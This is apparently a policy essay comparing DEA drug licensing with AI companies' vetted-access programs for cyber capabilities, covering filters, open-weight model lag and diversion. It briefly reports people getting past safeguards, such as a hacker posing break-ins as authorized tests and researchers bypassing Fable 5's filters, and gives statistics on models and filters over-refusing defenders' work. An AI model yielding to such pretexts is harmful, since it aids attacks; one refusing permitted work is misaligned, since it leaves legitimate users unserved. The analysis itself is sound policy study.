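Anthropic prohibits some activities for approved users at every CVP tier: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also prohibits any request with a stated malicious intent, though this rule will mostly catch careless attackers.

The ban on denial-of-service attacks probably blocks some honest testing, since companies sometimes pay testers to check whether their systems can withstand one. OpenAI's cyber abuse policy depends more on permission. It prohibits breaking into or disrupting a system with malicious intent, without authorization, or beyond what the owner authorized. This lets honest testers do more, but OpenAI usually has no direct way to confirm that the owner gave permission.

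At the Specialized tier, Anthropic reviews every applicant "in depth in collaboration with the US government". It doesn't explain which agency takes part, what information the agency sees or whether it can veto an applicant. Anthropic and the government are also working to make more organizations eligible, in the United States and abroad. A foreign power company's testers may therefore need at least the tacit consent of US officials to use Claude on their own country's grid. OpenAI describes no comparable government role in approving Red customers.

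Anthropic says it may turn down an organization at any tier if it cannot confirm what the organization does or if the organization's main business is not defensive security. It also considers whether someone could divert the capability or a government could compel the organization to hand over its access. It is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they may pass the capability on or use it for something else. Anthropic thus considers who will benefit from the work, which the DEA's rules on research mostly do not.

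### When approval decides who gets the model at all

Most of these rules loosen the filters on a model that the public can also use. Other models, such as GPT-6 Cyber and Mythos, are not available in any form to people without approval. Riley reports that Google did something similar in September, when it offered its Gemini 4 Argon model to vetted defenders first. This head start lets defenders find and fix flaws before attackers get the same model. It helps less once the model is public, whereas a permanent tier can keep giving defenders an advantage as long as the filters work.

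Anthropic may soon rely more on this second approach. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Anthropic has said that the CVP tiers will include new models as they appear. If it adds them during the pause, approved security staff will have models that the public can't use even for ordinary programming. That would make CVP approval more valuable, both to honest applicants and to people who might fake or steal it.

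These programs don't help biologists whose work gets blocked. The CVP changes only Anthropic's cyber filters, and the company's safeguards for biology research still apply in every tier. Daybreak loosens only OpenAI's restrictions on security work. A vaccine laboratory would need a separate program with its own reviewers, because a penetration testing certificate isn't evidence that someone can handle a virus safely.

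### No published count of applicants

OpenAI and Anthropic do not report on their program pages how many people have applied or how many they have approved or refused. In its April announcement, OpenAI said it aimed to expand TAC to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Anthropic attributes its slow Red Team reviews to high demand, which suggests that applications are arriving faster than it expected.

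The DEA's record of 28 applications and no refusals became public because GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked for it. An AI company's figures will stay private unless the company volunteers them or a regulator or legislature asks for them. A useful count would separate applicants the company refused outright from those it placed in a lower tier, because a penetration tester who asked for Red Team Access and got Defense Access still can't use Claude to write exploits. Without such a count, outsiders can't tell what share of applicants the Red Team requirements exclude.

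## Where the comparison between drugs and AI capabilities holds and where it fails

Drug registration is a useful guide for AI companies only if the two situations are alike in the ways that make registration work. The argument for borrowing from drug law has five premises:

1. The same thing serves lawful and harmful ends.
2. A gatekeeper can withhold it from people who don't qualify.
3. Who a person is helps to predict what they will do with it.
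4. Someone can trace how approved people use it.
5. The gatekeeper answers to somebody for its decisions.

If all of these hold for a capability such as exploit writing, a company that checks its users can expect to prevent much of the harm and keep much of the benefit. If one fails, the company may still have good reason to check its users, but it can't assume that a rule that works for the DEA will work for it too.

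### The same thing serves lawful and harmful ends

This premise holds at least as well for AI as for drugs. Just as the tester and the thief send the same exploit request, a vaccine designer and someone planning to misuse a virus could both ask which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives this example. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker who got help from leading models by presenting break-ins as authorized tests.

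The two cases differ in scale. Schedule I research had 819 registrants in 2020, whereas OpenAI set out to admit thousands of individuals within months. Security testing is routine work at any large firm, so licensing can do more good for AI than it does for a rare drug. It is also harder to run, because no review office could read a protocol for every penetration test. Mistakes are also more harmful, since an exploit for popular software can hurt anyone who uses that software, whereas a few stolen milligrams of a drug can hurt only a limited number of people.

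### How long a company can withhold a capability

The DEA controls the whole lawful supply of controlled drugs, though it has never controlled the illegal market. According to the Congressional Research Service, it sets quotas that cap how much of certain drugs manufacturers may make in a year. A scientist whom the DEA refuses can't turn to another lawful supplier. An AI company controls only its own models, so a tester whom Anthropic turns down can apply to OpenAI the same day or download an open-weight model without anyone's approval.

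Drugs and AI capabilities also differ in how long restrictions on them stay useful. A milligram of heroin is about as dangerous as it was in 1970, so a rule that withholds it doesn't go out of date. A company's check on who can use an AI capability protects much less once an open-weight model can do the same work. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that monitoring, classifiers and bans all depend on controlling access to the model. The loss of protection is permanent because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

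In that July 2026 analysis, the institute gave open and closed models the same 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each. It also ran them on the 32-step simulated network attack that Claude Mythos Preview had been the first to complete. For each open model, it then looked for the closed model that performed about as well and compared their release dates. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, made a similar comparison using an index of cyber ability and covered a newer model.

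| Open-weight model | Test | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Models released January to September 2025 | AISI's internal evaluations | 6 to 10 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI's short tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | AISI's short tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | AISI's simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Epoch AI's cyber index, in Barry | 6 to 7 months |

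The best current estimate of the lag is six to seven months, because it comes from the strongest open-weight model and agrees with AISI's result on the long attack. AISI puts more weight on its short tasks, which are more numerous and gave a shorter lag, so four months is also possible.

Anthropic's comparison also suggests a shorter lag. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, resembles Mythos Preview in its strong ability to build complete exploits on its own. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, four months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. But the two models may not be equally good at building exploits, and Anthropic competes with Z.ai.

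Other tests show that the gap depends on the task. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a benchmark of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). It did worse on longer work. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, a record for an open model but behind the leaders (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). Another Chinese model, Kimi K3, scored 32.2% in July, while top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

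A six-month lag can mean a large difference in ability. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports AISI's February estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model six to seven months ahead can handle tasks 2.4 to 2.8 times as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, so the true multiple may be higher.

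Open models already have serious attack capabilities. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment in which GLM-5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser, in an offline test and without human help, for about $1,000 each. It studied security fixes that the developers had published but users hadn't yet received, and worked out how to attack the flaws they repaired. The resulting web pages could read files on a visitor's computer. The same approach failed on Chrome. A company that refuses all exploit requests is therefore withholding something that a patient criminal can partly get elsewhere. An open model probably still can't take over a hardened company network, which GPT-6.2 Astra did in AISI's test.

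Open models' lag in cyber ability may not keep shrinking. Z.ai planned to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, during which only selected security partners could use the model, so even an open-weight developer saw some value in restricting access temporarily. In October, its rival Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its newest model before publishing the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Open models trail by less in general ability, an average of four months since January by Epoch AI's measure. If more developers hold back cyber skills in particular, the cyber lag could grow while the general lag stays the same.

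The spread of capabilities mostly makes licensing harder. A company has to keep revising what it restricts, and slow decisions harm it more than they harm the DEA. Fentanyl researchers waited a median of 56 days after completing their applications, and the same wait would use up more than a quarter of a lead of six and a half months. However, a wrongly approved attacker gains only a head start of some months, because he could have obtained the capability later anyway. The check should therefore end once it no longer serves its purpose. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests that once open models match a company's own, the company may do better to promote the capability to defenders than to ration it.

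### What a name and an employer predict

Wybitul makes the clearest case for checking users' identities, and proposes stricter checks for more dangerous topics. For moderately risky topics, an identity check costing under $2 per user would create a record for investigators and deter some people. Users would need a professional certificate for the riskiest topics.

Wybitul also argues that a company can introduce such checks without making any legitimate user worse off, by requiring them only for requests it would otherwise refuse. The user can then accept the refusal, as before, or go through the check. This argument is strong on false blocks but weaker on safety, because it depends on the check stopping the overwhelming majority of attackers, and nobody has yet published evidence that it will.

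Two broader works borrow from know-your-customer rules, which require banks to establish who their clients are. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends such rules so that virologists and others with real needs can use restricted capabilities, and notes that a company can later revoke access from people who abuse it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes a similar proposal but also describes how some customers evaded the banks' rules. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so these customers spread their money over several days or accounts. An attacker could divide a job between AI sessions in the same way. Verifying names helps because the company can add up one person's requests, but it won't see what that person asked a rival's model.

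Licensing can work even if identity doesn't predict behavior very well. It needs approved users to include a much smaller share of attackers than the public does, which is plausible because most criminals would rather not hand over a passport. Licensing is weaker against attackers who don't mind identity checks. An intelligence agency can set up a real company with real employees, and a trusted employee can be bribed. The DEA has the same problem with dishonest scientists.

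This premise is in principle about as sound for AI as for drugs, but the DEA has better evidence about applicants than AI companies do. It runs its own background checks and can rely on state authorities that license doctors and can revoke those licenses. Penetration testing generally has no such authority, so AI companies must judge reputation from certificates, contracts and credits for finding flaws. Some honest people will lack all of these. Wybitul notes that certificates don't exist in every country and suggests that companies approve such applicants by hand in the meantime.

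### Counting a drug and watching a service

Using a drug depletes a measurable supply. If the pharmacologist bought 10 milligrams and gave her mice 5, there should be 5 left in the safe, and an inspector can check. But the inspector can't tell whether the mice received the other 5. The pharmacologist could have sold them and written in her log that she gave them to the mice.

It is much easier to monitor approved users and cut them off with AI than with drugs, because AI users send each request to the company's computers. The company can in principle see what every approved user asks for and receives. If a security tester hired to examine a bank starts attacking a hospital, the evidence may be in the logs before the attack succeeds. The company can also cut off access at once, whereas a suspended scientist still has the drug until somebody collects it.

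The advantage ends when the output leaves the company's computers. A tester can sell a copy of an exploit without an inventory showing any loss, because the original is still there. Quantity limits are also much less effective. The DEA can judge whether 5 grams is too much for a mouse study, but an approved AI user may need only one good exploit to do great damage, and producing one would not look unusual.

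Exploits lose value in a way that drugs don't, because they stop working on machines whose owners have installed a fix. How much protection this gives depends on how quickly flaws are fixed. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites research finding that flaws already under attack stayed unpatched for a median of 9 days and an average of 34 after someone detected the attack. Users then have to install the fix, and as the Firefox experiment showed, attackers can study it to learn how to strike those who haven't. A company that catches a leaked exploit early can at least warn the software's maker, but the DEA has no comparable remedy once a stolen drug reaches the illegal market.

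Close monitoring also creates a risk that stock-taking does not. Security testers' requests can reveal their clients' unfixed weaknesses, so the logs would be valuable to a thief. Wybitul warns that tying real names to requests creates risks of surveillance and leaks, and recommends clear privacy policies and tools that analyze usage while protecting privacy.

A program may be able to trace use without doing so or publishing the results. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of ten programs that give academics access to AI models or computing. Nine stated who could apply, but seven reported no measure of use or results. Between five and seven, depending on how strictly the terms are read, didn't say who was liable for what users did, including colleagues added by the original applicant. In drug law's closed system, by contrast, some registrant is always accountable.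 Most of the ten programs hand out credits and accounts rather than lifting safety blocks, so they have less reason to watch closely, but one was Anthropic's verification program for life scientists.

### Whom the gatekeeper answers to

The comparison is weakest on who makes the rules and who can challenge them. Congress decided what the DEA must consider when it restricts a drug, and the DEA must first ask the Department of Health and Human Services for a scientific and medical evaluation. Any interested party can petition to change a drug's schedule. The Government Accountability Office can examine the DEA's records, and scientists who are denied registration can appeal. An AI company, by contrast, writes its own rules, can change them overnight, and sells the product they restrict.

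A company that sells access to its AI has reasons to be both lenient and strict about whom it approves. Each approval may bring in revenue, but one approved user who attacks a hospital could do the company enormous damage. Both incentives favor a large bank over a freelance bug hunter, because the bank brings in more money and approving it is easier to defend if something goes wrong. The DEA doesn't sell the drug, so its main temptation is to be too cautious. The public is more likely to blame it for a theft than for an experiment that never took place.

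Private control has the clear advantage of speed. OpenAI and Anthropic both rebuilt their programs within months when their models changed, while simplifying research on fentanyl-related substances took an act of Congress. Capabilities spread in about half a year, so a gatekeeper that needed a new law for every adjustment would always act too late.

Several policy groups nevertheless doubt that companies should decide alone. Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, argues that when a model can find flaws across widely used software, who gets it and when becomes a matter of public interest. It proposes a common framework for "Responsible Advanced Access". In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt call the OpenAI and Anthropic programs important but limited in scope, and want the US government to lead a larger effort.

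A US executive order of June 2026 set up a framework for federal agencies to preview the most capable models before other trusted partners do. The America First Policy Institute describes it as a formal but voluntary version of what programs like Trusted Access for Cyber were already doing. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* also calls the preview voluntary, though it puts the word in quotation marks. Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed*, however, reports that the order "requires" a 30-day government review.

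Government involvement doesn't by itself make the gatekeeper accountable. RUSI, a British defense think tank, observes that the order relies on a classified threshold and warns that the question of who may use these models is moving from open politics into national security. Applicants can't contest a threshold they aren't allowed to read. Drug law does better here because its criteria are public, and a company could do the same without any new law by publishing its own.

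### Does a head start help defenders?

Even if a company can withhold a capability for only half a year, defenders may be able to use the time well. *Asymmetry by Design* calls the strategy of giving defenders favored access "differential access". It describes a range of approaches, from promoting low-risk capabilities to everyone, through managed access with know-your-customer checks, to denying the most dangerous capabilities to all but a few. Defenders should get some advantage even under the strictest approach. Denying them access too would create what the report calls an "offensive overhang", in which organizations grow more vulnerable because attackers have tools that defenders lack.

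The best evidence so far comes from Project Glasswing. Mosk compared its first members, mostly large US technology firms, with Chinese and Russian firms that Anthropic's terms exclude. After the launch, firms with access disclosed more than twice as many flaws in their software as before, and about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws. They took no longer to fix them. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%.

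The share of flaws that were exploited fell largely because the total grew, while the number exploited did not change. The study therefore shows that disclosing many more flaws didn't lead attackers to exploit more of them, which had been a real worry, but it doesn't yet show that they broke into fewer systems. The comparison is also limited because China has different disclosure rules and Mosk could not observe whether users installed the fixes. Exploitation results were similar for large non-Chinese firms without access, so Chinese rules are less likely to explain the finding.

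Glasswing is also a poor test of licensing itself. Anthropic picked the members, most of them very well-known technology companies, and independent researchers couldn't join. After the launch, independent researchers who had worked only on the members' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other firms' code. Nobody learned what they would have found with Mythos, or whether some would have misused it.

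Uren calls restricting access "an unwinnable battle", arguing that open-weight models will soon make Mythos-level systems widely available and that governments should focus on securing computers instead. The release of GLM-5.3 two months later bore out much of this forecast. But the objection is strongest against the hope of keeping a capability from criminals forever. A six-month head start is still useful if defenders use it to fix flaws, as the Glasswing firms did.

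The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* objects instead that restrictions concentrate power in a few governments and companies and may draw money and attention away from patching and resilience. The worry about power is hard to dismiss because the first beneficiaries were some of the largest US firms. Whether restrictions draw attention away depends on how the gatekeepers use the time that restrictions provide. A later Lawfare article from the *Asymmetry by Design* team argues that managing access isn't enough and that somebody has to actively promote defensive tools to the organizations that need them. For example, a small water company that qualifies for access is no safer if it has nobody to use the tools.

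### Pathogens and export licences

Licensing for work with dangerous pathogens fits AI better than drug law does in some respects. Pathogens, like AI outputs, can multiply. A laboratory can grow a large stock from a tiny sample and still have the sample, so counting vials is a weak safeguard, and safety depends more on who enters the laboratory and how they work. Biosafety levels also rise with the danger of the organism, which makes them closer to AI companies' access tiers than Schedule I is. Wybitul uses these levels as a starting point for sorting biological questions by risk.

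Export licences are a closer comparison than drug registration for withholding access and checking identity. They can cover software and technical knowledge as well as goods, and officials consider the final user and the country as well as the applicant. Foreign suppliers may also sell what a licence restricts, a problem AI companies face with Chinese open-weight models. Mosk likens Anthropic's exclusion of Chinese and Russian firms to an export control imposed by a private company, and cites research showing that such controls depend on cooperation between countries to be effective. If other suppliers don't impose similar restrictions, the licence mostly burdens applicants.

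Neither drug registration nor export control solves the problem of holding an AI company accountable as gatekeeper, because the gatekeeper in both is normally a government. Drug registration is still the closest match for the routine work of admitting individual researchers, checking their plans and renewing their permission, but an AI company should look to export control when deciding how long a restriction is worth keeping.

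## What gets controlled and who draws the line

Before the DEA or an AI company can check an applicant, somebody has to decide which drugs or requests need permission. They can define the restricted category by form, covering anything with certain features, such as a molecule built like fentanyl or a question about viruses. They can also define it by effect, covering anything that does a certain kind of harm. A definition by form is easier to apply because nobody has to find out what the drug or request does, but it also catches harmless things that share the features. US agencies disagreed over which kind to use for fentanyl's chemical relatives, and AI companies face much the same choice when they train a classifier.

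### A whole class in Schedule I

Until 2018, the DEA put fentanyl variants in Schedule I one at a time as it discovered them, and traffickers could respond by changing the molecule again. Prosecutors could also use a 1986 law on unlisted lookalike drugs, but they had to prove in each case that the substance resembled a controlled drug in both structure and effect. Officials told GAO that juries could reach different conclusions about the same substance.

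In February 2018, the DEA issued a temporary order that put fentanyl-related substances in Schedule I as a class. A substance belongs to the class if it differs from fentanyl by one or more of five chemical changes and no schedule already lists it by name. It can belong before anyone has tested it or even made it. Congress extended the order several times and made it permanent in the HALT Fentanyl Act. The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) puts the class at thousands of chemicals, many with unknown effects. The act lets the Attorney General publish a list of members, but a substance that fits the definition is in Schedule I even if the list omits it.

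DEA officials argued that a structural definition gives everyone a clear rule. If the definition included effects, nobody would know whether a new variant was in Schedule I until a laboratory had tested it, and traffickers could sell it in the meantime. The agency also relied on a common working assumption in drug research that molecules with similar structures usually have similar effects on the body.

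Officials at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) thought that adding a test of effect would leave the government with fewer mistakes to undo later, because a substance would need both the structure and the drug activity that leads to abuse to be controlled. Congress had already used a definition like this for synthetic cannabinoids in 2012. They must fit one of five structural classes and also act on the same receptor as the main drug in marijuana. Civil rights groups had a further reason to want such a test, because without one a court can convict somebody over a substance that has no effect.

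The DEA normally can't schedule a drug if HHS recommends against it after an eight-part scientific review. But HHS had never reviewed a whole class of drugs this way and doubted that it could. Congress can schedule drugs without that review, and officials from both agencies asked it to schedule the class.

### How well structure predicts danger

By March 2021, HHS had assessed 15 members of the class and found that all were active opioids with high potential for abuse. That is good evidence for the DEA's assumption, but the 15 were not a random sample. The DEA picked them from 27 substances that forensic laboratories had already found, mostly in drugs from police seizures and undercover purchases. Traffickers presumably sell variants that work, so the result is much weaker evidence about the thousands of variants that nobody sells.

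The DEA had also scheduled by name 31 fentanyl analogues that would otherwise have fitted the class definition. It put five of them, including the surgical painkiller remifentanil, in Schedule II because they have medical uses. This sample isn't random either, since drug companies had developed some of these substances as medicines, but it shows that useful drugs can fit the definition. If the 2018 rule had existed before anyone developed remifentanil, its inventors would have needed Schedule I registrations to study it.

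The DEA has misjudged at least two substances by relying on their structure. In 1985, it temporarily scheduled benzylfentanyl and thenylfentanyl because they looked like controlled opioids, then released both in 1986 after finding no evidence of abuse potential. The 2018 definition leaves them out. However, benzylfentanyl turned out to be an ingredient for making fentanyl, and in 2020 the DEA began regulating it as a chemical rather than as a drug. A test based only on benzylfentanyl's effects on the body would not have revealed this use.

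The DEA also credits the order with discouraging new variants. Laboratory reports of fentanyl analogues not scheduled by name fell from 7,058 in 2016 and 2017 to 787 in 2018 and 2019. GAO did not try to establish the cause, and much of the fall may reflect a change in which analogues were counted. The DEA had scheduled 11 analogues by name shortly before the order, so the later count excluded them, although laboratories reported them 5,065 times in 2018 and 2019. If the earlier count included those 11, as seems likely, counting them in both periods gives a fall from 7,058 to 5,852, or 17% rather than 89%. The order may still have stopped traffickers from inventing new variants, but these figures are weak evidence that it did.

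### Getting out of Schedule I

A drug can leave Schedule I through an act of Congress or a DEA decision. In 2021, DEA officials knew of no case in which Congress had moved a drug to a different schedule. The DEA can act only after HHS completes its eight-part review and finds that the drug has either an accepted medical use or a low potential for abuse.

A drug normally needs FDA approval to count as having a medical use. Epidiolex, a seizure medicine made from cannabidiol, went from Schedule I to Schedule V in 2018 after the FDA approved it. An unapproved drug must instead pass a five-part test that includes well-controlled studies of whether it works.

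Getting a drug removed from Schedule I because of its low potential for abuse has been much harder. By 2021, the DEA had removed drugs on this ground only when their listing was temporary. One was TFMPP, which sellers promoted in combination with another drug as an alternative to ecstasy. The DEA temporarily listed it in September 2002 and removed it 18 months later, after HHS did not recommend controlling it.

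Petitions to reclassify a drug have taken about nine years on average, according to plaintiffs who challenged marijuana's status in court. They had an interest in showing the process was slow, but even half that time would be a long wait for a scientist with a promising compound.

Class-wide control makes the delay more harmful because a substance can enter Schedule I without anyone having studied it. Researchers must then get Schedule I registrations before they can produce the evidence needed to release it. In 2019, a federal working group recognized this problem and recommended pairing class-wide control with a faster process for moving substances out of Schedule I. HHS would review four factors instead of eight, and the DEA would have to act within 90 days if a substance had no potential for abuse, or 180 days if the potential was low. Congress adopted class-wide control but not the faster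 process, as the Congressional Research Service notes, although several rival bills included one.

### Filtering by topic and by likely harm

An AI filter that blocks everything on a topic resembles the fentanyl rule. Anthropic used one for biology in Fable 5, the version of its Mythos 5 model that it released to the public in June 2026 with stronger filters. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that, at launch, the filter blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model. Anthropic knew this would frustrate honest users, but building a more precise filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

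In August, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules with advice from experts, describing harmless uses in detail, and retrained the filter. In the company's tests, the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so professional biologists gained little. But Anthropic narrowed its category within two months, whereas the definition of the fentanyl class hasn't changed since 2018.

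For cybersecurity, Anthropic defines its categories mainly by effect. In July, Anthropic published four of them, with the treatment it intends each to receive on Fable 5:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware development, hiding from security software, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Exploit development, penetration testing, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until the company can limit access to people it trusts |
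| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Secure coding, incident response, log analysis, malware reverse engineering | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Whether work is prohibited depends on how much more it offers attackers than defenders. A laboratory can measure whether a molecule activates opioid receptors, but nobody can measure what a stranger will do with an exploit, so an AI company has to predict harm from the conversation.

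Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July, describes how its filter works. A small detector monitors the model's internal activity during every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block them. Anthropic trained the filter on examples of harmful exchanges, so it enforces rules about harm partly by recognizing requests that resemble those examples.

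The DEA's argument about loopholes is also weaker for AI. A trafficker can escape a structural definition only by inventing a different molecule that still works as a drug, but an AI user can often get past a text filter just by rewording the request. Rewording makes it easy to avoid a ban on particular words, though a ban on all biology is hard to get around this way.

### How often filters block honest work

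Some false blocks are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company considers probably harmless but blocks anyway, so that fewer harmful ones get through. The company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The DEA accepted a similar tradeoff when it scheduled untested substances, but a blocked Fable 5 user at least gets an answer from a weaker model.

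Early users found that the margin covered much ordinary security work. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, told CSO that Fable 5 sent his routine incident response and basic forensics work to the weaker model. Anthropic lists incident response as benign. One tester's experience can't show how often this happened, but it suggests the filter was reacting to the topic of security as well as to likely harm.

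A small test published by seconds0 found no such problem with textbook questions on computer security. Fable 5's cyber filter blocked none of the 15 questions, while its biology filter blocked every high-school biology question. But a filter that blocked 18% of such computer security questions would still pass all 15 about 5% of the time. The questions also didn't cover real code or real attacks, which are mostly what defenders need help with.

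The most detailed measurements still come from Campbell and colleagues, who studied student defenders using models from 2024. The models refused 34.3% of requests to analyze malware and none of the requests to analyze logs. The researchers also tested what best predicted a refusal. A predictor that used a prompt's overall meaning ranked a refused prompt above an answered one 83% of the time. One that used only attack-related words and claims of authorization did so 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models had therefore learned something subtler than a list of forbidden words, but they still seem to have refused defenders because their requests sounded like those of attackers.

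These figures measure refusals by the models themselves, not by the separate filters that companies now use. The clearest published figure for those filters is relative. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic expected the filters on Opus 5 to step in about 85% less often than those on Fable 5. That is a large improvement, but it doesn't show how often the filters still step in. An 85% reduction could mean a fall from 20% of requests to 3% or from 2% to 0.3%, which a security team would experience very differently.

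Most of the change came from a decision to treat source code and binaries differently. Opus 5 will look for flaws in source code for anyone, but not in binaries, the finished programs that users run. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have their own source code, while attackers often have only the binary. The rule is sensible but has exceptions. Anyone, including attackers, can download the source code of Firefox, and a hospital that wants to check a medical device may have only the binary.

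### A worm that Claude would not discuss

AppSec Santa, a one-person security newsletter, documented a false block of a defender's request. In spring 2026, its author was studying a new variant of Shai-Hulud, a worm that had got into a tool for the password manager Bitwarden. The worm checked victims' computers for active logins to AI coding assistants, including Claude Code. When the author asked Claude Code to explain how the worm stole those credentials, a filter blocked the request and linked to the CVP.

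The author applied at noon, citing published work on the worm, and had approval by 3:27 p.m. Claude then answered essentially the same question. The author thought the block was right and that the quick approval showed the system was working as intended.

It is a good result for an author with published work to cite. But Anthropic's July list classifies malware reverse engineering as benign, which suggests that nobody should need approval for it. Anthropic's current CVP page, however, lists malware analysis and incident response among the uses of Defense Access. Both can be true if the safety margin keeps catching benign work, but a defender who reads both pages can't tell whether to apply.

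### What approval can't unlock

The CVP has always separated work that users can get approval to do from work that stays blocked for everyone. In July, the program's page said that Anthropic blocked dual-use work by default but would adjust this for defenders with a legitimate need. The block on prohibited work could not be adjusted. This makes the prohibited category stricter than Schedule I, since scientists can get permission to study Schedule I drugs, even heroin.

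A permanent ban is easiest to defend when honest users can do their job without the banned capability. A penetration tester, for example, can show that she reached a company's files without writing ransomware to encrypt them. A ban on techniques for hiding from security software is harder to defend, because testers need them to check whether a firm would notice a stealthy intruder. Anthropic prohibited both for Fable 5, though it acknowledged that defenders regularly use such hiding techniques.

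Anthropic seems to have relaxed this restriction since then. Red Team Access now covers building attack tools and imitating real attackers, which would be difficult without some evasion. The bans that apply in every CVP tier mostly name outcomes, such as extortion and mass destruction of data, rather than techniques. This is closer to control by effect, which suits approved users better because the company already knows who they are and can look at what they are trying to achieve. The published list isn't exhaustive, though, so Claude may still refuse a technique that a red team needs.

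### What to publish

Anthropic's category list is a good start because applicants can see examples and reasons. A company should also publish:

- which tier, if any, unlocks each category
- the share of legitimate requests that its filters block in each category, for the public and for approved users separately
- when it last reviewed each category, and what evidence would lead it to release the capability

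The company should measure absolute block rates on requests from real defenders. Anthropic already does something similar internally. For Opus 5, it sampled real security traffic, had an AI model pick out the purely defensive sessions, and compared how often different filters blocked them. An outside group should check some of the model's labels, because a model that makes the same mistakes as the filter would miss the filter's false blocks.

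Publishing the categories gives attackers some information, but they can already learn where the line is by sending requests, which honest applicants are much less likely to have time to do.

### When to release a capability

Restricting a capability only gives defenders more time, so a company should lift the restriction once models that anyone can use without approval do the same work about as well.

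Anthropic's rules for finding flaws already apply a version of this test, treating a flaw as high-risk only if other widely available models can't easily find it. Its framework for rating jailbreaks (prompts that get around a filter) applies the same logic to Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw that month would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

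Under pressure, the company made its filters stricter. On June 12, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's filters. The model had found several software flaws for them and shown how to exploit one. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models found the same flaws, and at least eight could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company still trained a new filter that blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, even though it expected the filter to interrupt more ordinary coding. Anthropic had an interest in making the incident look minor, but if its tests are right, the new filter blocks almost nothing that attackers couldn't get from weaker models.

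"Widely available" needs a careful definition. If Anthropic releases a capability because OpenAI offers it, and OpenAI then loosens its rules in response, both could end up offering something that neither would have released alone. Open-weight models are a better baseline because nobody can withdraw them.

A company should also compare models task by task, because a model can catch up on one skill and not another. In a test on open-source software with all safeguards off, Anthropic found that Opus 5 made some progress on 79.4% of targets, almost the same as Mythos 5's 80%. But Opus 5 built only 4 complete exploits, compared with Mythos 5's 13. If an open-weight model had the same profile, that would be a reason to lift controls on flaw finding but not on exploit development.

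Each restriction on dual-use work should expire unless the company renews it with new evidence. The DEA's emergency orders are supposed to expire after two years, or three if extended, but Congress kept extending the fentanyl order without a completed review of the class. Two years would be far too long for AI, because open-weight models trail closed ones by only six to seven months on cyber tasks. A review every three months would catch most changes while they still matter. Bans such as those on writing ransomware don't need an expiry date, because defenders would gain very little from lifting them even if every open model could write it.

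## Diversion: how much leaks from approved users

The drug system has far more data on diversion than any AI program does. In 2023 and 2024, pharmacies filed 36,756 reports of stolen or missing controlled drugs and researchers filed 29 (Dorsey, 2025, *DEA Reporting Requirements, Reporting Tools, & Drug Trends*). These counts give AI companies little reassurance that approved researchers rarely divert drugs, because most of the pharmacy reports concern lost parcels and miscounts, and a researcher who misuses her own stock is unlikely to report herself.

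### What a diversion rate measures

A diversion rate depends on what counts as an event, who is in the population and how long the period is. For example, DEA's *Registration Program Overview & Updates, DRR* (2024) lists 68,911 registered pharmacies in March 2024, which works out to about 267 reports per 1,000 pharmacies a year. But some pharmacies file many reports, so only 16% reported anything over the two years, according to Dorsey.

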